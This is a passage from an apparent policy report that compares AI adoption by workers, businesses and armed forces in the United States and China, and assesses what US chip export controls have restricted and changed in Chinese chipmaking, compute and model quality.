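China's strength in using technology supports part of that conclusion, because capable firms are better at finding substitutes, but it also makes losing access more harmful. Refusing a computer to a Soviet institute that would have let it overheat did little harm, while refusing chips to a company ready to use them can delay its work. The embargo's small effect on Soviet computing is therefore weak evidence that controls on China will have little effect, unless China's diffusion deficit is much worse than its manufacturing record suggests. Controls on China could do more damage at first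 than CoCom did, then lose their effect sooner as Chinese firms learn to replace what they cannot buy.

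## How fast is AI being adopted in the United States and China?

Americans are adopting AI at work at least as fast as they adopted computers. But most use it lightly, few employers have reorganised around it, and its effect on national productivity is still hard to detect. China has more users and a more ambitious national plan, but there is much less evidence about how its businesses use AI. Both countries' armed forces are buying AI, and the US military already uses it to help choose targets.

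"Adoption" can mean several things. A law clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter every few months has tried AI, while one who keeps it open all day is a daily user. The firm's work changes only when the partners redesign a process, such as contract review. Even then, the firm's measured productivity rises only if it handles more work with the same staff or the same work with fewer people.

### Many American users, few redesigned workplaces

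The main American surveys cover different groups and different stages of adoption. The polling company Gallup surveys employees and posts the results on its tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the bureau's latest figure from a Goldman Sachs note published in December. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies about profits in *The state of AI in 2026*.

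| Stage | Latest American figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trying AI | 53% of employees use it at work at least a few times a year | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Regular use | 32% of employees use it at least a few times a week | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Daily use | 16% of employees | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Any use by a business | 25% of establishments | Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg, December 2026 |
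| Redesigned work | 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done | Gallup, May 2026 |
| Financial results | 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit | McKinsey, August 2026 |

Daily use is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that a year earlier, 45 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10 percent used it every day. Over the following year, the daily share grew by more than half and the broader share by less than a fifth. Daily use is also concentrated in a few industries, reaching 44 percent in technology companies and 29 percent in finance, but no more than 17 percent in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

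*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 41 percent of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI. Part of this gap exists because most firms are small, while most people work for larger ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the adoption rate rises from 18 to 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. The rest of the gap probably comes from employees who use chatbots on their own initiative at companies that haven't adopted AI.

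The Census figure has risen by about seven percentage points in a year. At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by the middle of 2030. Readings from before November 2025 can't be added to this trend because the survey question then covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", while it now covers any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company that used AI only for its accounts could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Businesses expect a similar or slightly slower pace, with 28.2 percent expecting to use AI within six months. They may be too cautious, because the current figure is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months ago.

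These surveys count a business as a user whether it uses AI for one task or a hundred. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures adoption by task instead. Its survey listed the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which ones AI helped with. In pooled data from four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, two out of five tasks had adoption rates above 20 percent, but none had a rate above 70 percent. The paper calls this "widespread but shallow", and it means that people doing nearly identical work often differ in whether they use AI.

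The benefits are also uneven. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Most workers did not use AI even once a month, while 9 percent said it saved them at least eight hours a week. That 9 percent accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

There is less evidence that organisations have redesigned work around AI. In Gallup's May survey, 65 percent of employees in organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, over four times the share who strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate. This resembles the early electric factories, which replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts.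 The comparison is loose because "strongly agree" is a demanding test and employees may not notice changes made in other departments.

### Little of it shows up in output yet

Saving time doesn't always raise output, because a worker who finishes a report an hour early may start another one, spend the hour improving it, or go home. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) made an early estimate of how much the saved time could raise productivity. In late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time. About a quarter of workers were users, so the saving came to 1.4 percent of all working hours. A standard economic model converts this into a potential productivity gain of 1.1 percent. That is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, not extra growth every year, and it assumes that workers put the saved time to use. Generative AI use has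 grown a good deal since then.

Software is the best place to look for larger gains, because AI is especially good at writing code and programmers adopted it early. In a 2026 study described by MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users, so faster coding moves the delay to those steps. A 30 percent rise in releases is still large for such a new technology, since American factory owners took decades to get gains of that size from electric motors.

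Company accounts show less of an effect from AI. McKinsey's figure of 37 percent was no higher than the year before, and it includes companies that report only a slight effect. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found that only 1 percent of management teams at S&P 500 companies had quantified AI's effect on their earnings. Many of the others may have benefited without being able to measure it.

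National statistics are hard to interpret. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in recent years in both Europe and the United States, but they don't claim that AI was the cause. Software and finance firms might have grown faster anyway. Building data centres has also raised American output, regardless of adoption, because it counts as investment. Goldman's economists put spending on AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of the US economy. That spending reflects how much use investors expect, and some of the data centres it pays for won't be running for a year or more.

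### Compared with computers and the internet

In 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked Americans whether they used generative AI at work. To allow a comparison with computers, they used nearly the same wording as a question about computer use at work that the government began asking in 1984. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, 27 percent used generative AI.

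Outside work, AI has spread faster than computers did. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts overall use of personal computers at 20 percent three years after their mass introduction, and overall use of generative AI at 39.4 percent in August 2024. The internet also took longer than AI to reach that level. Bick and colleagues have since raised their estimate for late 2024 to 45 percent, so such surveys can be off by several percentage points.

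AI's lead over computers in speed of adoption has probably widened since. Workplace use of AI had reached 41 percent by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Government surveys suggest that American workers reached that level with computers around 1990, about nine years after the IBM PC came out. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly computers spread, because many people who said they used one in 1984 were working at terminals connected to mainframes, which companies had been buying since the 1950s.

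But a computer was a much bigger commitment than ChatGPT, which anyone with a browser can try for free. In the early 1980s an employer had to spend thousands of dollars on each machine and train somebody to use it, so a worker who had one generally used it a lot. In late 2024, by contrast, only about a third of those who used AI at work did so every working day, and the technology assisted between 1 and 5 percent of all working hours. Fast early adoption is also a poor predictor of when productivity will rise. A quarter of American workers had computers by 1984, but productivity didn't surge until more than a decade later.

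### China's users, targets and businesses

The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 249 million users of generative AI in China in December 2024 and 602 million a year later, or about 43 percent of the population. The count includes people who use AI for any purpose, including entertainment, so it measures how many people have tried AI.

App rankings offer an outside check. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, cites a ranking in which Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 324 million monthly users in June. ChatGPT had almost 995 million worldwide. The Chinese apps among the top 20 AI apps had about 1.3 billion monthly users in total, and the American ones had just over 1.4 billion. These totals count someone who uses three apps three times, and some users of Chinese apps live outside China, but the figures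 make it plausible that several hundred million people in China use AI regularly.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for putting AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport, energy and government. The plan calls for AI devices, applications and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by about 2030. Rhodium Group considers these targets vague and hard to quantify. A phone with a built-in AI assistant is an AI device, so ordinary phone sales could take China much closer to 70 percent even if factories don't change how they work. The plan is better evidence of what officials will reward than of what businesses will do, and officials who have to meet a target have reason to define adoption broadly.

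Official figures on business use are scarcer. In early 2026 China's industry ministry said that more than 30 percent of manufacturers above a certain size were using AI. The authorities also publish showcases, including a directory of over 560 industrial uses of private 5G networks, which Beijing wants to use to carry AI in factories and ports. These examples show that a use has worked in at least one place, but not how many other factories have adopted it.

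Another official measure counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. China's National Data Administration said that daily consumption rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in mid-2025. But the number would have risen sharply even if the users and their tasks had stayed the same, because a model that reasons at length before answering can use many times more tokens than one that answers at once.

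China's shortage of computing power may be the best independent evidence that AI is in serious use there. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built AI computing capacity stood idle, after local governments and speculators built data centres that few customers wanted. By August 2026 Rhodium Group described China's domestic infrastructure as struggling to meet demand. Some of that demand comes from training models rather than from businesses using them, but the change from idle capacity to shortage still indicates that China has found more uses for AI.

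Chinese companies also have a weaker base in business software. Many American firms first get AI as a new feature in a program they already pay for. According to Rhodium Group, 37 American vendors of online business software earned more than $1 billion each in 2024, and no Chinese vendor did. This fits Jeffrey Ding's finding that China trails in cloud computing and other unglamorous business technology. The gap could matter less if AI makes it cheap for companies to build their own software. Chinese companies could then skip vendors' products, much as China went straight to mobile payments without first adopting credit cards.

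### Comparing the two countries

China's 43 percent and Gallup's 53 percent are not directly comparable, because the Chinese figure covers any kind of use by the whole population, including children and pensioners, while Gallup's covers only employed adults' use at work. A closer match to the Chinese figure is the 54.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI outside work in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. That figure still excludes the youngest and oldest people, who probably use generative AI less, and it is about half a year more recent than the Chinese one. After allowing for both differences, adoption rates in the two populations may be fairly close.

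Business figures are harder to compare. The Census survey includes very small businesses, while the Chinese ministry counted only manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or roughly $3 million. "AI" in a Chinese factory may also mean a camera that spots faulty parts, a technology that predates ChatGPT by years. China's higher figure, 30 percent against 25 percent in the United States, is therefore not evidence that its companies are ahead. Nobody seems to have asked Chinese workers Gallup's question about transformed work in a comparable survey.

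Rhodium Group instead compared what China can supply with what the United States and its partners can. It divided the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications, and scored each side from 0 to 4 on each layer, mostly by market share. The United States and its partners, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, dominate chips, cloud computing and applications, and have a slight edge in communications networks. China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices such as phones, drones and robots, and leads in energy. Rhodium Group rates the two sides as roughly equal in AI models, although the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023.

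This comparison helps judge who could adopt AI widely, but it doesn't measure actual adoption. For example, China assembles about half of the world's exported smartphones, but foreigners use most of them. The scores also compare China with a group of countries that includes the United States, so the United States alone would score lower in several layers.

Rhodium Group thinks China has chosen to compete on deployment partly because American chip restrictions limit what it can do at the frontier. Chinese companies offer cheap open-weight models that are good enough for many jobs, and they can draw on a huge manufacturing base to put AI into machines. But deployment also needs chips, especially for agents, which use far more compute to work through a long task and check their results than a chatbot uses to answer a question. In 2025 American companies spent ten times as much on AI data centres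 as Chinese companies did. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, has argued that top models matter more for business customers, who profit from extra intelligence, than for consumer products. If he is right, China's strategy should work better for chatbots and robots than for office work, where American firms are focusing most of their effort.

### Armed forces: purchases, pilots and changed operations

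Military announcements mix up the same stages. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts that capped future spending at $200 million each, mostly for prototypes. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff, and within about two months more than a million people had used it. That is very fast by military standards, but the figure includes everyone who has tried a chatbot, many of them presumably for routine tasks such as drafting memos.

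The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, has gone further. It combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, and uses AI to pick out possible targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. By then, more than 20,000 people were using the system. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it. The corps reported that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It had redesigned the work over years of exercises, held every few months, with programmers sitting beside the soldiers and changing the software as they went. The figures are the corps's own and come from exercises, in which no enemy was shooting back or jamming the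 data.

By 2026 American forces were using such tools in war. In March, during the campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI was helping his staff sift in seconds through data that had once taken hours or days, while people still decided what to shoot. His statement is good evidence that AI has entered the daily work of a headquarters, though a wartime commander is not a neutral source and faster targeting may not be better targeting.

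Autonomous weapons have been adopted more slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports. A headquarters can install new software over a weekend, whereas drones need factories, spare parts, trained crews and a plan for using them.

The Chinese military is harder to observe, and most of the public evidence concerns its purchases. In a September 2025 study, CSET analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the military and its suppliers published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies won many of them, but so did universities and young private firms with no history of defence work. Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis would predict this.

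Procurement notices don't show whether the goods arrived, worked or changed how a unit fights. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned models from DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that used them to drive itself. Reuters could not establish how many of the products described in such documents had been built. The documents also leave out classified work, so they may understate what China has. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders, and perhaps its own generals, have little idea how its AI would perform in combat. On public evidence, the American military is ahead in changing its operations, but part of that apparent lead may exist only because it publishes more and fights more often.

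### Will AI agents do the adapting?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that the slow stages will stay slow. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will control how AI spreads, over decades. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They describe four stages, each with its own speed limit: progress in AI methods, which can be very fast; building useful products; individuals adopting those products; and organisations changing to make good use of them.

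Safety is one limit on how quickly AI spreads. Where mistakes can kill people or ruin lives, organisations test new tools slowly and prefer simple ones, often with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which turned out to miss two thirds of cases. Laws, professional rules and the way organisations work also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor question the early figures on generative AI too, arguing that if 40 percent of Americans use it but it assists only a few percent of working hours, it's not clear that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies.

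People who expect faster change reply that AI can do much of the adapting. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents, uses its software and messages colleagues. A company with such an agent would have little to redesign. Aschenbrenner expected many firms to put off the tedious work of integrating weaker models, then adopt agents all at once when that work was no longer needed. Where some redesign was still necessary, agents might rewrite the software, prepare the records and train the staff.

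The task survey by Bick and colleagues partly supports each side. Clerical workers use AI much less than expected given how much of their work it could do. Bick and colleagues suspect that privacy and compliance rules, along with modest technical skills, explain the gap. Use is also low in some work that involves care or safety, where someone has to answer for mistakes, while people with a lot of freedom in their jobs use AI more than expected. These patterns look like the institutional limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But workers who have learned to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, so use within existing jobs may keep deepening even if no one redesigns the work.

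The coding results are a harder test for the view that agents will do most of the adapting, because agents are most capable at programming and face few legal barriers there. If agents could already do most of the adapting, releases should have risen nearly as much as code, but they rose only a sixth as much. Aschenbrenner's supporters can fairly answer that he was describing better agents than the ones programmers had during the study. That is probably true, but it turns the argument into one about future capability, which adoption figures don't measure.

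New companies could also make it matter less that old ones reorganise slowly. A company founded around AI agents has no old procedures to protect, just as the new American factories of the 1920s had no old shafts, and it takes much less time and money to start than a factory did. But a new insurer still needs a licence, and a new hospital still needs doctors who will sign off on its decisions, so new companies should make the most difference in software, marketing and other lightly regulated fields.

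The figures show that many people use AI but that American businesses have not yet reorganised around it. They don't show how long that reorganisation will take. Productivity could look much as it does now whether the large gains are three years away or twenty, because the J-curve suggests that firms can appear to make no progress while they adapt. The figures also don't show which country is ahead in redesigning work, since China publishes almost nothing on it. A steep rise in Gallup's 14 percent, or software releases beginning to grow as fast as code output, would be an early sign that the faster view is right.

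National surveys are also a poor way to watch for recursive self-improvement. The Census Bureau's 25 percent figure weights every establishment equally, so it would change by less than a tenth of a point if a handful of AI companies handed over most of their research to their own models.

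## What have US chip controls restricted, and what have they changed in China?

American controls began in 2022 as a ban on selling China the fastest AI chips and the tools to make them. By late 2026 they also covered memory and foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. They have badly slowed China's production of AI chips and left its companies short of computing power, but the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones.

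### The rules and the forecasts behind them

Most of the rules depend on a chip's "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

| Date | Technical test | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
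|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of at least 4,800, and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second | Caught the A100 and H100 but not the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | Score of at least 4,800 whatever the links, with lower limits for chips that pack their performance into a small area | Caught the A800 and H800 but not the H20, which scores about 2,370 |
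| December 2024 | Separate memory chips that carry more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre | Did not catch the H20, whose memory is already attached |
| January 2025 | Quotas for most countries, starting at a combined score of 790 million up to the end of 2027 | None, because the government dropped it before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Memory or link speeds as high as the H20's | Stopped H20 sales until the summer |
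| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Let Nvidia apply to sell the H200 |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that give Chinese companies a combined score above 12 million, and advanced chips for five more countries | Covers advanced chips anywhere in the world |

Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes successive rules as "reflecting shifting views on AGI timelines", or how soon AI will match people at most mental work. The rules rarely contain a forecast, though, so the evidence for what officials expected comes from what they said at the time and how they set the limits.

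The October 2022 rule came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT. Officials had been following "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute, according to chip historian Chris Miller in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". BIS therefore set a fixed limit, unlike the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, which rose with the market. A fixed limit made sense if more compute kept producing better models, whether or not a decisive breakthrough was close. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* later reported that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a leading model might take millions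 by 2030.

Nvidia's A800 and H800 kept the full processing speed of the chips they replaced, so in October 2023 BIS stopped using the speed of data transfer between chips as a criterion. It set lower limits for small, dense chips because buyers could otherwise have combined many of them to match a banned chip. It also extended licensing to about forty more countries through which chips might reach China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, expected to update the rules at least once a year, which suggests she thought the technology was changing too fast for any criterion to stay effective for long.

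The December 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. Such models need far more inference and therefore more fast memory. BIS also restricted two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List. The benefits of stopping a country from making its own memory and processors come over many years, so this rule makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest than for one that expects an early finish.

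### Three tiers, for four months

In its last full week, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, got quotas starting at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country. Large cloud companies that met security conditions could build more, but put no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

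Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim of the rule was to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and countries it trusted. No other rule seems to have assumed such fast AI progress. Its quotas ran only to the end of 2027, and rationing chips to friendly countries is hard to justify unless the next few years matter a great deal. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said in March 2025 that he expected something like AGI within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's term. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, warned that middle-tier countries might form a bloc instead of choosing between American and Chinese suppliers.

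In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied.

### The H20, the H200 and rented chips

President Trump changed his policy on Nvidia's H20 chip twice in about three months. Early in 2025, three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. In April the administration began requiring a licence, which stopped the sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue in return. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

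David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that August that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. If progress is gradual, selling a rival an older chip gives away little, and the administration hoped to benefit from keeping Chinese developers on American technology.

The December 2025 deal to allow H200 sales to China, in which the US government takes 25 percent of the revenue, is a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 scores almost seven times as high. IFP estimated that with chips of this generation, Chinese laboratories could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money. Applicants must certify that their sales to China won't reduce the supply to American customers, but IFP points out that BIS gave no method for checking this.

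The rule of November 2026 moved in the opposite direction. Chinese AI companies had been legally renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were mapping the practice by August. Under the new rule, data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s, or roughly a tenth of the compute that OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. So although the rule's stated purpose is to hinder the training of advanced models, it also covers much smaller deployments for inference.

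BIS put the rule into force on the day it was published and invited comments afterwards. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often keep this procedure for emergencies. The rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. The haste may therefore have had as much to do with a scandal at Commerce as with any expectation that AI would advance very fast.

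### Chinese chip production

Miller judges the controls by three measures: how well China can make chips, how good its models are, and how much of the world's AI infrastructure its companies supply. He finds the largest effect in chipmaking, where restrictions began before the AI rules. In 2018 the United States started pressing the Netherlands to block sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and cost over $100 million each. SMIC would have received its first in 2019. The October 2022 rules restricted more chipmaking tools, and Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar controls. Miller thinks that without these measures SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC.

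China makes very few AI chips. Miller cites a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei, the country's main designer of them, would produce only 200,000 in 2025. In 2024, Chinese companies legally imported around a million Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market. Until that year, Huawei's largest supplier was the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, from which it obtained over two million chips through a shell company. TSMC believed the chips were for another customer.

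More recent figures support this. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports tight controls, measures 2026 output in equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. He estimates 6.89 million for American companies, which have most of their chips made in Taiwan, and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, making the American figure at least 43 times as large. Feith also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the difference is growing. Blablová and Rahman, of the research group Epoch AI, think Chinese hardware has been catching up on a range of technical metrics, but they find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

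Few Chinese AI chips have gone abroad either. In July 2025, Miller could find only one example, a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia that the Malaysian government later disowned.

It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened in China without them. Each of Miller's measures also has other causes. Foreign customers might prefer Nvidia anyway, because developers know its software. Chinese laboratories have less money as well as fewer chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese government may also have spent more on chipmaking because of the controls, in which case China's present output already includes part of its response to them.

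Washington stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again within months, but Beijing began discouraging purchases just as Washington relented, so low sales after July are a poor measure of American policy's effect. Miller suggests, while admitting that the evidence is weak, that the controls contributed to China's idle data centres of early 2025. By signalling that AI chips were important, the controls may have led state-owned firms to buy more than they could use.

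### Shortages and leaks

*America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency by the technology analyst Dan Wang, puts America's compute at about seven times China's, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times. Any such ratio depends on whether one counts chips by location or by user, and on how many smuggled chips one assumes.

Chinese companies have acknowledged chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had to restrict access for developers, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve them all. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, said that year that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making inference scarce or expensive.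 Executives have a reason to blame US controls when their companies fall behind, but turning developers away hurt DeepSeek itself, so it is stronger evidence of a shortage than their statements are.

The shortages would have been worse if the controls had kept out every restricted chip. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and corporate records to show that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, often through other Asian countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, several times Huawei's expected output for 2025.

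Part of their evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of the difference is legitimate, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. But the servers that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia have such a high average price that many of them probably contain AI chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from the firm's private data, so outsiders can't check it.

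The November rule seems to have had an effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. However, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

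### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on general benchmarks. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so a single measurement depends partly on when it is taken.

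Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found that two Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test, with *How far behind are open models?* finding four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because public questions end up in training data. American laboratories may also have better models that they haven't released.

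Even nine months seems a small lag for a country with a sixth or a ninth of the compute. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose leading developers use four times as much training compute each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given result to a third. Together these are worth a twelvefold increase every year. A rival with the same methods and a sixth as much compute will reach each level when the leader's effective compute has grown sixfold since it got there:

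lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 6 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.72

A sixfold gap amounts to a lag of about nine months, and doubling the gap to 12 times would lengthen the lag only to a year. The growth rates are illustrative. With slower growth the sixfold gap would mean a longer lag, about 15 months if effective compute only quadrupled each year.

The two countries' totals are also a poor guide to how much compute any one laboratory has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Companies use much of their compute to serve customers or for things other than AI. China could therefore narrow the gap at the frontier without acquiring more chips, by giving more of those it has to a single project.

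A follower also needs less compute than a pioneer, because it can skip the experiments that failed. DeepSeek showed how much a shortage can encourage efficiency. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used several new techniques that greatly reduced the cost of training and running it. Chinese laboratories have also used distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, which gives them some of the benefit of American compute without acquiring the chips. Anthropic, whose models these laboratories want to copy, has urged the US government to disrupt the practice.

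The compute gap probably matters more once a model is finished. In spring 2025, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary from the research institute RAND, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year but that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute. The forecast of parity was too optimistic about China, but the rest of the argument has held up better, since running a finished model for millions of users still takes a great many chips. Parrack adds that if AI can do AI research, more compute also means more researchers and experiments, so the gap in chips could begin to widen the gap in models.

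### What stricter or looser controls would do by 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two policies. In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two projections for 2030, one in which Chinese chip production expands slowly and one in which it expands quickly.

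| Policy | American lead in 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese expansion | 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes the most difference if China fails to expand its own production. It then increases the American lead in 2030 from 5 times to 17 times, because Chinese companies have little to replace what they lose. If Chinese factories do well, strict enforcement increases the lead from 3 times to 5 times. On the illustrative growth rates used above, a lead of 3 times corresponds to a lag of about five months, and a lead of 17 times to about fourteen months.

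Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Both scenarios also assume that the government can stop smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has not done so far.

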